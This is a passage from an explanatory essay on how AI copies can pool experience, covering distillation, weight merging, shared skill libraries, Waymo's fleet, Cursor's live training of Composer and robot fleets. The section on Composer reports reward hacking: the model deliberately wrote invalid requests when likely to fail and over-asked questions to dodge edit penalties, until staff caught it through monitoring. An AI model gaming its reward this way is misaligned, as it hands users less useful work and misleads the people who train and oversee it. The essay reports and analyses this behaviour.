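Combining specialists can produce a model with very broad abilities. DeepSeek reports that its finished model ranked 23rd among human competitors on a leaderboard for programming contests and, with much more computing, earned a perfect score on the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Very few people, if any, could do both. But the teachers had learned from rewards, so this isn't evidence about what a pool of imitators could do. We also can't tell how much of the ability came from combining the specialists rather than from earlier training.

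According to *ACLArena*, distillation gives the student almost no guidance about options it rarely tries, because p(v) is close to 0 for them. So if one pharmacy copy has found an unusual method that works, a student that never attempts the method may not learn it from that copy. Training on the copy's records would show the student the method directly. The student may also pick up hidden traits that nobody meant to teach.

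### Four agent skills compared

*ACLArena* compares these methods under controlled conditions, which developers' reports seldom do. Its team first trained one model on the four skills in sequence. The customer service stage, which began with training on examples, cut the model's search score from 45.2 to 14.6 and its mathematics score from 23.3 to 6.0. The final stage, on following instructions, used only reinforcement learning and restored some of both skills, which fits what Zhu and colleagues found.

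The team then tried to recover what the model had lost:

| Model | Mathematics | Search | Customer service | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate specialists | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |
| One model trained in sequence | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| The same, after distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| The same, after pooled fine-tuning | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Average of the four stages' weights | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
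| Shared model with separate add-ons | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

Pooled fine-tuning restored nearly all of the search skill but badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. Distillation gave the best balance among the three methods that put everything into one set of weights, but it can still weaken one skill while restoring another. In a separate test with only the search teacher, the student's search score rose from 14.6 to 48.4, above the teacher's 45.2, while its customer service score fell from 34.0 to 15.8.

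Averaging did worst on customer service, but this was not a fair test of copies that learn separately. The team averaged four successive versions of one model, two of them from before it had learned any customer service.

The last row shows the team's own method. It starts from the kind of shared model that pooled fine-tuning produces, freezes its weights, and adds a small set of extra weights for each skill, trained by reinforcement learning. The system chooses which set to use based on the instructions and tools it is given. The method scored within about a point of the specialists on everything except mathematics.

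Separate add-ons avoid much of the interference because nobody merges them. They may be all a company needs to cover a thousand jobs, since it could keep one for each job and load whichever a customer wants. But the team hasn't tested problems that require two add-ons at once, like the one that needed both the economist and the physicist.

### More models in the merge

The weight merges described so far combined two to four models. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, went up to nine. They trained specialists in nine subjects, such as algebra, biology and programming, at seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, and tested 10,866 merged models. The average prediction error after merging k specialists closely followed

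error = floor + A/(k + b)

where A and b are constants for a given size of model. If b is 0, merging five specialists closes 80% of the gap between one specialist and the floor, and merging nine closes 89%. Most of the improvement came from the first five or six. Larger models had lower floors.

The derivation of this formula treats each specialist's change as a random draw around an average change, and the floor is the error of a model that has moved by exactly that average. This suggests that adding specialists brings the merged model closer to the average change but can't take it beyond that, much as adding examples to a batch only makes the gradient less noisy. If the formula held for far more specialists, a hundred would close 99% of the gap to the floor, and increasing the number to a million could close only the remaining 1%.

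Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, are more pessimistic. In their theory, merging N models reduces one part of the error slowly, in proportion to 1/√N, while the penalty for differences between tasks grows at least in proportion to N. When they merged image classifiers for 6, 8, 10 and 12 tasks, performance got steadily worse as the number of tasks grew.

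The two studies measured different things. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested their mixed merges on the same nine subjects each time, so adding a specialist could fill a gap. Li and colleagues wanted the merged model to do well on every task that went into it, so each added specialist also added a task. A company that merges copies trained on a thousand jobs likewise needs the merged model to do all of them well.

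Extending the pessimistic formula to a thousand models would still be a mistake. In the proof, the penalty grows in proportion to N because the size of each training step also grows with N. Copies that all train at a fixed rate might not incur this penalty.

Li and colleagues also found that longer training can make specialists harder to merge, although standard theory for federated averaging predicts that more training between merges helps. Each extra step moves a specialist further from the others, and some of the merged classifiers got worse as training increased from 1,000 to 4,000 steps. Copies that learned the most during a week apart might therefore be the hardest to combine.

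### Do separately trained copies compose?

In an online discussion of how well AI copies could work together, one participant doubted that fine-tuned copies could combine what they had learned. Another replied, much as Hinton does, that all large-scale training already depends on doing so, and that this works even when some of the weight changes are slightly out of date. In this view, the only open question is how much the delays reduce efficiency.

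The doubter was instead thinking of copies that specialise, and argued that a model trained only on DNA sequences should predict them better than a model of the same size that also learns computer code. Once copies have specialised, they no longer have identical weights to update. The other participant wasn't convinced that the specialist would be better, and added that specialists could still share updates with copies that have the same specialty.

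In the experiments, copies that learn different subjects from examples and merge once at the end can lose a third of their performance or more, which supports the doubter on that point. But the second participant has the stronger case overall, because an operator can choose a better procedure. In the one that participant described, millions of copies do ordinary work, and when a copy meets something new or difficult, it sends a few kilobytes of text to a central cluster. The cluster trains all the time and sends out small updates, so hardly any copy is more than a few hours behind. This is pooled fine-tuning with frequent updates, and some companies already retrain models on user sessions in a similar way.

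Sending records to a single learner also avoids the problem of scale. The weight merges in these studies combined at most 12 separately trained models, and DeepSeek's distillation used somewhat more than ten teachers, so neither shows that a million sets of weights could be merged. Far more copies can send records to one learner, as they did in AlphaStar's training. One DeepSeek cluster runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, sealed-off computer environments where copies can practise and take tests.

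A central learner can still suffer interference, as the model in *ACLArena* did when pooled records damaged its ability to follow instructions. If it trained each week on only the latest difficult cases, it would in effect be learning from examples in stages, and the model that Zhu and colleagues trained that way lost most of its ability at logic. The operator would probably have to keep mixing records of old jobs in with the new ones.

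## Experiments on shared memory and skill libraries

Shared memory leaves the weights unchanged, so it avoids interference between them. Many systems store the procedures that copies write as short text files, sometimes with a small program attached, in a collection called a skill library. In 2025 and 2026, several teams measured how much these shared stores help.

### The life of one rule

Most of these systems work in much the same way. After an attempt, a language model reads the trajectory and summarises whatever might help next time. It compares the summary with similar entries in the store, then adds a new entry, rewrites or deletes an old one, or changes nothing. When a new task arrives, a search program finds the entries closest to it and puts them in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts.

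Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) traced one rule through this process in *FederatedSkill*. They ran three agents built on different models (Qwen, GLM and Kimi), and a fourth agent on a server merged what the three wrote. In one family of tasks, the agents drew up weekly production plans. The instructions could give the starting backlog and the first week's demand as a single total, which the agent had to split.

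The Qwen agent had trouble with such a total and wrote a rule to get the backlog by subtracting the demand for week 4. In the next round, the Kimi agent added advice on reading tables laid out horizontally, and the server merged it without losing Qwen's rule. A round later, the Qwen agent got another version of the task, saw that its rule was too specific, and changed "week 4" to the first period.

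Four rounds later, the Kimi agent had to make a plan that began in week 3 with a total of 598.24, of which 98.24 was demand. It followed the rule, got a backlog of 500 and passed. Yang and colleagues gave the same task to a Kimi agent that had learned only from its own attempts. It entered the whole 598.24 as backlog, counting the 98.24 of demand twice. Its notes included a reminder to check the total at the end, but no formula for splitting it. Over the nine tasks in the family, the agent with the shared library passed eight and the one that learned alone passed four.

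Weight averaging couldn't have passed this rule on, because the three models don't start from the same weights. Text can pass a rule between any two models that can read it.

The same channel also passed on a harmful note. In another family of tasks, the agents compared two versions of a register and reported the changes. The GLM agent wrote a table of the field names to use for the kinds of register it had seen, and the server passed the table to Kimi but not to Qwen. The next task concerned data-centre hardware, which the table didn't cover. Kimi used generic field names and failed, although the task gave the right ones. Qwen read the names from the task and passed. The GLM agent also had the table, yet it solved all eight tasks in the family, so a note that one model handles well can mislead another.

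### Four models with and without other users' notes

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these comparisons in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, on ShareMem, a system they described in September. ShareMem can add advice on how to do a task to a shared pool, but it keeps each user's preferences in that user's own store. An entry about ordering drinks may therefore include advice to look up the customer's preferred temperature, but not what any customer preferred.

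An agent first merges each lesson into its own user's notes, and only accepted changes go on to the shared pool. Before a task, the search program picks at most five entries from the user's notes and the pool combined. Hu and colleagues compared this with an otherwise identical system that searched only the user's own notes. Both had the same limit, so the shared version couldn't do better just by giving the model more to read.

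They used three benchmarks. The first has 252 tasks on recorded web pages, where the model must choose the right button or field and the right action at each step. The second has 771 orders and bookings for 56 users, and the third tests whether a model follows coding rules that a user gave in earlier sessions. All scores are out of 100:

| Model | Web steps: own notes | Web steps: shared | Assistant tasks: own notes | Assistant tasks: shared | Coding rules: own notes | Coding rules: shared |
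|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 43.06 | 47.16 | 26.93 | 29.10 | 66.41 | 69.32 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 44.17 | 47.96 | 22.57 | 25.03 | 78.37 | 78.53 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 40.67 | 43.13 | 18.33 | 19.67 | 56.24 | 57.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.29 | 47.64 | 21.88 | 23.13 | 68.07 | 69.01 |

Sharing raised all twelve scores. The gains were 2.35 to 4.10 points on the web, about 1.8 points on average for assistant tasks, and 0.16 to 2.91 points in coding. These gains are modest, and the smallest could easily be chance. On the web tasks, a user's own notes added about 7 points over having no memory, and other users' notes added about 3 more. Sharing also improved reliability less than average success. Gemini, for instance, succeeded on all three tries at 4.93% of the assistant tasks with shared notes and 5.06% without them.

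The web test favoured sharing by design. Hu and colleagues simulated 20 users and gave each website's training examples to one user and its test tasks to another, so no user had its own notes about the site it was tested on. When they redistributed the same examples so that about half of the test tasks had relevant notes in the user's own store, sharing added only 1.30 points. When 99% did, sharing lowered the score by 0.13 points. This fits Patel's guess about his consultants. It also suggests that a thousand copies in a thousand different jobs would seldom need one another's notes, except when a copy changes jobs or a task spans more than one job.

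### Whose experience went into the pool

The notes in the web test came from demonstrations by people. Hu and colleagues also replaced these demonstrations with the Qwen model's own attempts, mistakes included. With demonstrations, the shared system scored 46.60 and the system with only the user's notes scored 41.92. With the model's own attempts, the scores were 40.70 and 40.39, so nearly all the benefit of sharing disappeared.

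Filtering the attempts recovered part of it. In a further test, the agents started with no notes and learned only from attempts whose share of correct steps met a threshold. With the threshold at 90%, the shared system scored 38.97 and the other scored 36.22. But applying the threshold requires someone who knows the right steps. As with the game-playing programs, copies gain little from pooling their own attempts unless something grades those attempts.

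Sharing preferences as well as experience did not reliably help. Hu and colleagues tested a version that could also retrieve other users' preferences, labelled as belonging to somebody else. Its average score was lower than ShareMem's for every model on both benchmarks that involve preferences. In one case, a user wanted a milk tea with extra ice, but the agent ordered it hot, as another customer had, and attributed the choice to the user's own earlier preference. Such mix-ups explained only about 3% of the failures in which the agent had seen other people's preferences, but nearly 11% for Gemma in coding.

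A larger pool wasn't better either. For the coding test, Hu and colleagues built one pool that only added entries and another in which the model could also merge and delete them. On three sets of conversations, the first grew to between 462 and 493 entries, while the second ended with 40, 17 and 1. The smaller pool scored higher each time. A pool of one entry beat a pool of 493, which suggests that the copies had little useful experience to share in this test.

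### Three other systems

Yang and colleagues tested their shared libraries on 20 families of office tasks. When all three agents used the same model, sharing raised the average success rate from 37.4% to 45.8%. The average gain was 5.82 points with three different models, and 4.82 points when the software around the models also differed. In the same-model test, six families stayed at 0% with or without sharing, which suggests that those tasks were beyond the model even with notes from the other agents.

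The server didn't give every agent the same library. It rewrote entries to suit each model and kept a record of what that model tended to get wrong. On five of the families, with 41 tasks between them, Yang and colleagues also tried a single library for everyone. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

| Agent | Own notes only | One library for all | Tailored libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
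| Qwen | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| GLM | 20 | 23 | 27 |
| Kimi | 16 | 18 | 23 |

The agents solved five more tasks with the single library than they did alone, and 18 more with the tailored libraries. Copies of one model should need less tailoring than three different models, although they may still need some if they do different work.

In *SkillClaw*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated eight users over six days. Each night, an agent studied the day's trajectories and proposed changes to the shared skills. The system kept a change only if it outperformed the old version in a trial. By the sixth day, success had risen from 54.01% to 60.34% on social tasks such as summarising messages, from 22.73% to 34.55% on search, from 11.57% to 21.80% on creative work and from 24.00% to 32.00% on safety tasks.

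These figures are weaker evidence for pooling than they look. They compare the system with its own first day, not with eight users who each learned alone, so they can't separate the effect of sharing from the effect of practice. Some of the rise may also be luck. The search score rose from 30.00% to 34.55% after a night when the system only retested skills it already had, and the entire improvement on safety tasks also came after such a night.

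A smaller test by Ma and colleagues is more informative, and suggests that notes help more with missing facts than with judgement. One round of updates raised success at saving a report from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had not known where to put the file or what format to use. Success at working out deadlines from messages, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

*Agent KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) filled a store with lessons from other benchmarks, drawn from about 7,500 general-question tasks and 3,000 records of solving programming problems. With the store, GPT-4.1 rose from 55.15% to 61.21% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and o3-mini rose from 23% to 31.67% on repairing software. The agent made one attempt, received advice drawn from the store, and tried again without being told whether its first answer was right, so some of the gain may come from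 the second try. When GPT-4.1 had three attempts both with and without the store, the gain on GAIA was 5.46 points. The paper also reports a gain of 18.79 points, which compares the best of three attempts with the store to a single attempt without it.

### Adding contributors

None of these four studies varied the number of contributors while holding everything else fixed. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) describes a small experiment that comes closer. Ten agents each answered 50 questions and shared their successful attempts and the rules they drew from them. Their success rate reached 0.62, which a single agent needed 500 questions to match. The ten agents therefore learned ten times as fast, with no loss from splitting up the work.

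The total amount of experience was the same in both cases, so this saved time but did not make better use of the experience. The ten agents worked through the same 50 questions in different orders, so an agent could often find another agent's successful attempt at the question it was working on, which makes sharing unusually easy. Ten agents are also too few to show where the returns begin to diminish. With the illustrative critical batch size of 1,000 used earlier, ten copies would also learn almost ten times as fast as one.

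In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) built a much larger pool, with 35 to 37 agents contributing to each store and 34 reading from it. They stored pieces of successful trajectories instead of summaries, and an agent partway through a task could search for moments that resembled its own situation. They report that agents succeeded more often, took fewer steps, and gained more as the store grew.

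A bigger store doesn't necessarily come from more contributors. For the household tasks, Kim and colleagues began with 85,615 pieces from three models, and the whole population added only 1.4%, for a total of 86,833. The store for web tasks more than doubled, from 8,547 pieces to 20,102, so it is the better place to look for an effect of many contributors. No one has tested how the gains would change between ten copies and a million.

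### A relay of saxophone students

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel doubts that written notes can pass on experience. He imagines a student who plays the saxophone for one session, her first, and writes down what she learned. The next student, who has never played, reads her notes and then tries, and so on. Patel argues that however many students take a turn, no text will let the last one play well at the first attempt. He says the experience has to get "into the brain" at some point, and he expects the same of many skills that AI systems will need at work.

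Patel's saxophone example is most convincing for skills that the model lacks altogether, like the six families of office tasks that stayed at 0%. It seems right about the students, who are complete beginners and have to train their lips and fingers as well as understand instructions. But the agents in these experiments could already read a web page or fill in a spreadsheet, so they are more like a professional saxophonist who reads a colleague's notes about the acoustics of a hall.

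The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* takes the opposite view, arguing that a long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), short memories and detailed documentation can replace changes to the weights for most practical work. For example, a model with a million-token window might need half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half lasts 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the memories and compresses them. On this view, the memories hold information about one workplace, while gains in intelligence come with the next model.

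The author suspects that notes have worked poorly so far because models are bad at writing them. A model has to guess what a fresh copy won't know and how that copy will react to a sentence. In *SkillOS*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show that training can make models better at this. They froze the weights of one copy of a small Qwen model, which did household tasks in a text-based simulation, and trained a second copy to edit the first copy's skill library. They rewarded the second copy mainly when the first succeeded at later tasks.

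The worker succeeded at 47.9% of the tasks with no memory, 53.1% with an untrained editor and 61.2% with the trained one. It succeeded at only 50.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model, edited the library without this training, so knowing what to write down for a particular reader is evidently a separate skill. This supports the essay's optimism about notes, though the worker could already do this kind of task about half the time without memory.

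### A textbook from an unknown field

Byrnes, who had wondered how much time merging copies would save, made a broader argument against notes in 2026. He thinks discussions of continual learning treat it as a problem of losing track of information, when the harder problem is building new knowledge. In his thought experiment, a language model is trained on data with every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, removed. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, however long it reasoned.

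His reason is that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, produces each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers, each building on the results of the layers below it. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. If training has put these ideas into the weights, the lowest layers can recognise them immediately. Otherwise, the model has to work them out in sequence within a single pass, and it may run out of layers. It starts the next token from the bottom layer with the same weights, whereas the brain of a person who studies the book for a month changes between readings of a page.

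One participant in the discussion replied that reasoning step by step removes this limit, because a model can write down what its top layers worked out and its bottom layers can then read it. With D layers and T tokens, the model can perform up to D × T steps in sequence. But the top layer can pass on its results only through the chosen token, which carries at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries.

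The participant also pointed out that the model keeps the intermediate results each layer computed for the earlier text, as well as the text itself, and that later tokens can use them. After a good explanation of matrices, the results stored at its final full stop might represent the idea richly enough to have the same effect as changing the weights. This only partly avoids the bottleneck, because each layer can use only what lower layers produced.

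Byrnes answered that a model's own reasoning is just more text added to the textbook. If no text can explain eigenvectors to such a model in a single pass, its own notes won't either. The participant accepted that this would settle the matter for linear algebra if no such text existed, but thought one might exist. They suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, try several, and notice when one isn't working. They agreed that current models are bad at this. They also doubted that AI research requires learning on such a scale, since the field's main concepts are already in the training data.

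The two disagree about whether a sufficiently good explanation can exist, and nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question. The studies of shared memory don't test this, because they gave models new procedures in familiar fields.

### What the new proofs say about notes

Byrnes also offered indirect evidence, writing that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, for all their achievements, had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. Results from later in 2026 make this harder to maintain. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximation. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann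 hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

The second proof also shows how large a project copies can complete by building on written results. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Even at one token per line, that is 17 times what a million-token context window can hold, so no copy with a window that size could have held the whole proof in context at once.

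But Lean makes notes unusually dependable. Once Lean has checked a lemma, a copy can use it without understanding why it is true or worrying that its author made a mistake. A note about how to calm an angry customer has no such guarantee. In the discussion, Byrnes raised a similar objection to using an earlier Lean-based system as evidence, because people developed mathematics for centuries without a proof checker.

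The proofs also differ from the thought experiment in the source of the knowledge. Number theory and complexity theory were in the models' training data, and developers can train models on large numbers of graded proofs. A new construction might come more from that training than from anything a model wrote down while working on the problem. These results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that language models can only rearrange what people have already done, but much weaker evidence against Byrnes's narrower claim that a model with fixed weights can't acquire a whole new field from text.

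### An imitator that doesn't learn like its demonstrator

Byrnes's argument was specifically about imitation. Suppose a program learns a video game by reinforcement learning, and an imitator trains on the complete record of its progress from random to skilled play. The developers then freeze the imitator's weights. Byrnes expects the imitator to reproduce the kinds of play it saw, but not to keep improving for another ten million moves as the original program might. To keep improving, it would have to simulate millions of changes to another network's weights while its own stayed the same.

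One participant trained a small network with a running memory to imitate 50 steps of a simple learning rule, and found that it kept learning until step 100. But that rule only has to find which of several options gives the highest reward. Byrnes accepts that a model can imitate a few steps of learning, but doubts that it can imitate years of learning.

By the same reasoning, a frozen imitator of a pharmacist could learn from shared notes about new drugs and how other pharmacies do things, but it wouldn't develop over twenty years as the pharmacist would. If Byrnes is right, that lasting learning has to come from an outer training loop, a program that gathers records and repeatedly changes the weights. Imitating a person doesn't supply this loop, so the designer has to add it, and the case for the system's safety then depends on what the loop trains on. Training on fresh human demonstrations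 would keep the system an imitator, while training on the copies' own successes would gradually select for whatever works.

That kind of selection can still happen when the weights are fixed. Ma and colleagues' system kept a new skill only if it beat the old one, Kim and colleagues stored only successful attempts, and Ouyang and colleagues trained their editor on a reward while the worker's weights stayed frozen. If the worker is an imitator, its behaviour will drift towards whatever the notes recommend, which may not be what its demonstrator would have done. People can read the notes and see the drift, but *Prosaic Continual Learning* warns that training models to write short, useful memories may also make those memories hard for people to understand.

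## Deployed systems that already learn from many copies

Companies already pool experience from deployed driverless cars, coding assistants and robots. Large general models learn much less from use, although far more copies of them are running.

### Three hundred lifetimes at the wheel

All of Waymo's robotaxis run the company's own driving software, so a lesson from one car's trip can change how every car drives after the next release. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. *Waymo Safety Methodology* equates 127 million miles to more than 150 human driving lifetimes, or about 850,000 miles each. That is a high estimate, since a person would have to drive 14,000 miles a year for sixty years to reach it, but even by that measure the fleet has driven about 320 lifetimes. It covers more than four million miles a week, or nearly five lifetimes, according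 to a Waymo statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026).

The cars also crash much less often than people do on the same streets:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

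The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rate. For the last row, Waymo raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes it assumes people don't report. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Two other studies support the general result. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million miles, found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than the human rate for any of the 11 crash types examined. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, did its own count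 over about 50 million miles, including only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

It's hard to say how much of this comes from pooling, because other factors would help even a car that had learned only from its own trips. The cars have sensors that watch every direction, and they don't get drunk, drowsy or distracted. Waymo also trains and tests its software in simulation. The company chooses where to operate, and its comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with hardly any snow.

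The comparison is also with the average driver, and that average includes drunk drivers. In other research, Waymo has compared its software with an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger, but it can't do this for crash rates because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. So the figures don't show that Waymo has passed the individual human limit in depth. At the average human rate, about five drivers in six would go a lifetime without a serious crash, and the best drivers presumably have a lower rate.

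But this also suggests why pooling could help with driving in particular. Most people never have a serious crash to learn from. A fleet with 320 lifetimes of driving will have encountered many of the rare situations that lead to crashes, much as a million pharmacy copies would come across a rare drug reaction.

At intersections, the gap has not visibly widened as the fleet has grown, though we might expect it to if more shared miles kept making the cars safer. By June 2026, after nearly five times as many miles, Waymo had 15 injury crashes of this type where human drivers would have had 404, again a reduction of 96%. This is weak evidence against further learning, because the earlier interval was so wide that the remaining crashes could have halved without our detecting it. The fleet had also moved into new areas, where the software may have had more to learn.

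### A coding assistant with a new version every five hours

Waymo doesn't publish how it uses its fleet's miles in training. Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, has described its process in more detail. The tool includes Composer, a model that reads and edits a user's code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how Cursor trains the model on live sessions.

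Client software records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions, turns the responses into rewards, and adjusts all of Composer's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. This is pooled fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and each copy's weights stay fixed between updates.

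At Steinhardt's rate of 500 tokens a minute, a billion tokens equals nearly four years of nonstop thinking. Each cycle therefore draws on at least several years of experience, and Cursor can run four or five cycles a day.

The measured gains are small by comparison. In tests that gave some users the improved version of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, but that isn't a gain in skill. Jackson and colleagues don't give error ranges or say how many updates produced these changes, so we can't calculate a rate of learning.

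The gains may be modest partly because a user's reaction is a poor guide to what the model should have done. For example, a user may delete a good edit because they changed their mind. Jackson and colleagues call the training signal noisy and say that progress requires large batches, which fits what McCandlish and colleagues expected of harder tasks.

Because Cursor's update cycle takes only about five hours, nearly all of the sessions come from the version it is training. Five hours would have been far too long for OpenAI Five, whose data went out of date within minutes. Jackson and colleagues don't report how quickly Cursor's data loses its value.

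Most of Composer's ability probably comes not from live sessions but from Cursor's usual method, which is to train the model in simulated coding environments where a program can check the results. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports that a later version trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. The live sessions are meant to supply realistic user behavior, because simulation copies a computer well but a user badly.

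### Rewards that Composer learned to avoid

Training on live sessions also taught Composer two bad habits. One involved the requests it writes to read files or run commands, which must follow a particular format. Cursor at first threw away any session with an invalid request, so Composer was never penalized for one and learned to write them deliberately when it was likely to fail at the task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

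Composer's other habit was asking the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so asking let it avoid a penalty. This habit was harder to recognise because programmers often want to be asked when their instructions are unclear. But the reward never penalised asking too many questions, and the rate of editing began to fall steeply. Cursor's staff noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

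Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely with live users but also harder to get away with, since people who need working code will complain. They say each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This seems right for failures users can see, but an edit with a hidden fault may stay in the code for months, and Cursor would count it as a success. A pharmacy would have the same difficulty with a wrong dose that causes harm slowly.

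They also expect feedback to become less frequent as the model takes on longer jobs. Composer now gets feedback from the user within an hour of suggesting an edit. If it works in the background for most of a day, each round of learning will take at least that long, however many copies are working. The reward should be clearer, because the user will be judging finished work.

### Robots that learn from one another's attempts

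Robot trials come closest to measuring what pooling itself adds. For *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking shelves, brewing tea and packing shoes. One shared policy, the network that chooses a robot's movements, controlled them all. The robots worked for four hours and collected about 60 robot-hours of experience, including moments when a person took over to correct them. A central computer trained the policy on all of this experience and kept sending the robots new weights.

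The policy's average score rose from 0.88 to 0.95. A policy trained only to imitate human demonstrations scored 0.76. Most of the gain came on the four long tasks, which take three to five minutes each. Their average rose from 0.79 to 0.91. Each step of a long task earns partial credit, so 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of the drinks came out right. The trial compared training methods, not fleet sizes, so we can't tell how a single robot would have done with the same method.

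*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) varied the size of the fleet. It covers five tasks, each with its own policy. People first trained every policy with demonstrations and corrections, which brought average success to 81.0%. After that, they only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and put the objects back, and average success rose to 97.3%.

The method uses failures to choose which successes to train on more often. When a robot fails, the program takes up to three seconds of the record from shortly before the end and searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The policy then trains more often on what the successful robots did next, and never on the failed actions. One robot's failure can therefore help every robot learn a solution that another has already found.

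The largest test was packing a phone. The robot had to put a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and the phone into a box and close it. Two robots that had contributed nothing to the training made 120 attempts with each policy:

| Who or what controlled the robot | Success |
|---|---|
| People steering it remotely | 75.0% |
| Policy trained by people | 79.2% |
| After pooling from 8 robots | below 79.2% |
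| After pooling from 16 robots | 86.7% |
| After pooling from 96 robots | 98.3% |

The 96 robots worked from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for the operators' lunch. They made 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours, which is about sixteen weeks of full-time work for one person.

Each robot had the same time to collect experience, so a larger fleet collected more in total. Going from 16 to 96 robots cut the failure rate from 13.3% to 1.7%. A power law with the exponent of 0.3 used earlier would predict a fall only to 7.8%. The 1.7% comes from two failures in 120 attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%, and the figure for 16 robots is also uncertain. Still, these results show no sign that returns had begun to diminish by 96 robots, though that is far fewer than Patel's million consultants.

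Pooling experience from only eight robots made the policy worse at packing phones and assembling a stool, possibly because the pool had too few kinds of success to learn from. Human corrections gathered on a single robot also made the policy worse at the harder tasks. It may have adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits, which is a reason to want experience from several copies even when one could gather enough alone.

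When the 16 robots' policy trained on successful attempts picked at random, its success rate at packing phones fell to 64.2%, well below its starting rate. Searching for relevant moments instead made the rate 22.5 points higher than random selection did, about twice the gain from going from 16 robots to 96.

### Past the operators by imitation

After the first stage, this policy learned entirely by imitation, copying recorded actions from the robots' own successful attempts. It ended up outperforming the human operators on all five tasks, by an average of 16.7 points. This is the selection effect described earlier, and a pass or fail mark on each attempt was enough to produce it.

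The human baseline is easy to beat, though, because the six people who set it were steering the robot remotely, which is much harder than putting a phone in a box by hand. The policy outperformed people at operating this robot, but it remains far below the limit of what one person can do by hand.

It also needed a lot of human work. The fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute outside the lunch break, and somebody had to judge each one and reset the table. A typical attempt took up 1.58 gigabytes, or about 13 billion bits, and the operator's mark added one more bit, which the program needed to tell successes from failures.

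The robots sent in records whenever they finished an attempt, rather than learning in rounds like the copies in the earlier example. Some robots took much longer than others, and a fault of some kind occurred every 22 minutes on average. *Learning from Fleet Experience* estimates that the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts if each update had waited for one from every robot.

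The robots received new weights on a fixed schedule. Of the three intervals tested, 500 training steps worked best, with 86.7% success, compared with 80.0% at 1,500 steps and 75.0% at 100 steps. The shortest interval may have done worst because the robots gathered too little experience with each version. Copies may need to merge often, as Byrnes guessed, but these results suggest that merging too often can lower success.

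### What the large general models learn from use

The copies of a chatbot work for hundreds of millions of people, but they don't learn from one another while they work. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a developer freezes a model's weights when deploying it, so telling the model it did a good job doesn't change them. Early in 2026, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* found no leading model that updated its weights from use.

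Chatbots have memory features that summarise a user's conversations into a profile and put it in the prompt at the start of the next conversation. This is shared memory on a very small scale, since only the copies talking to that user can read it.

The models' general knowledge changes between versions. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a fixed cutoff date for each version, such as January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A copy of either model has to look up anything more recent, however long it has been running.

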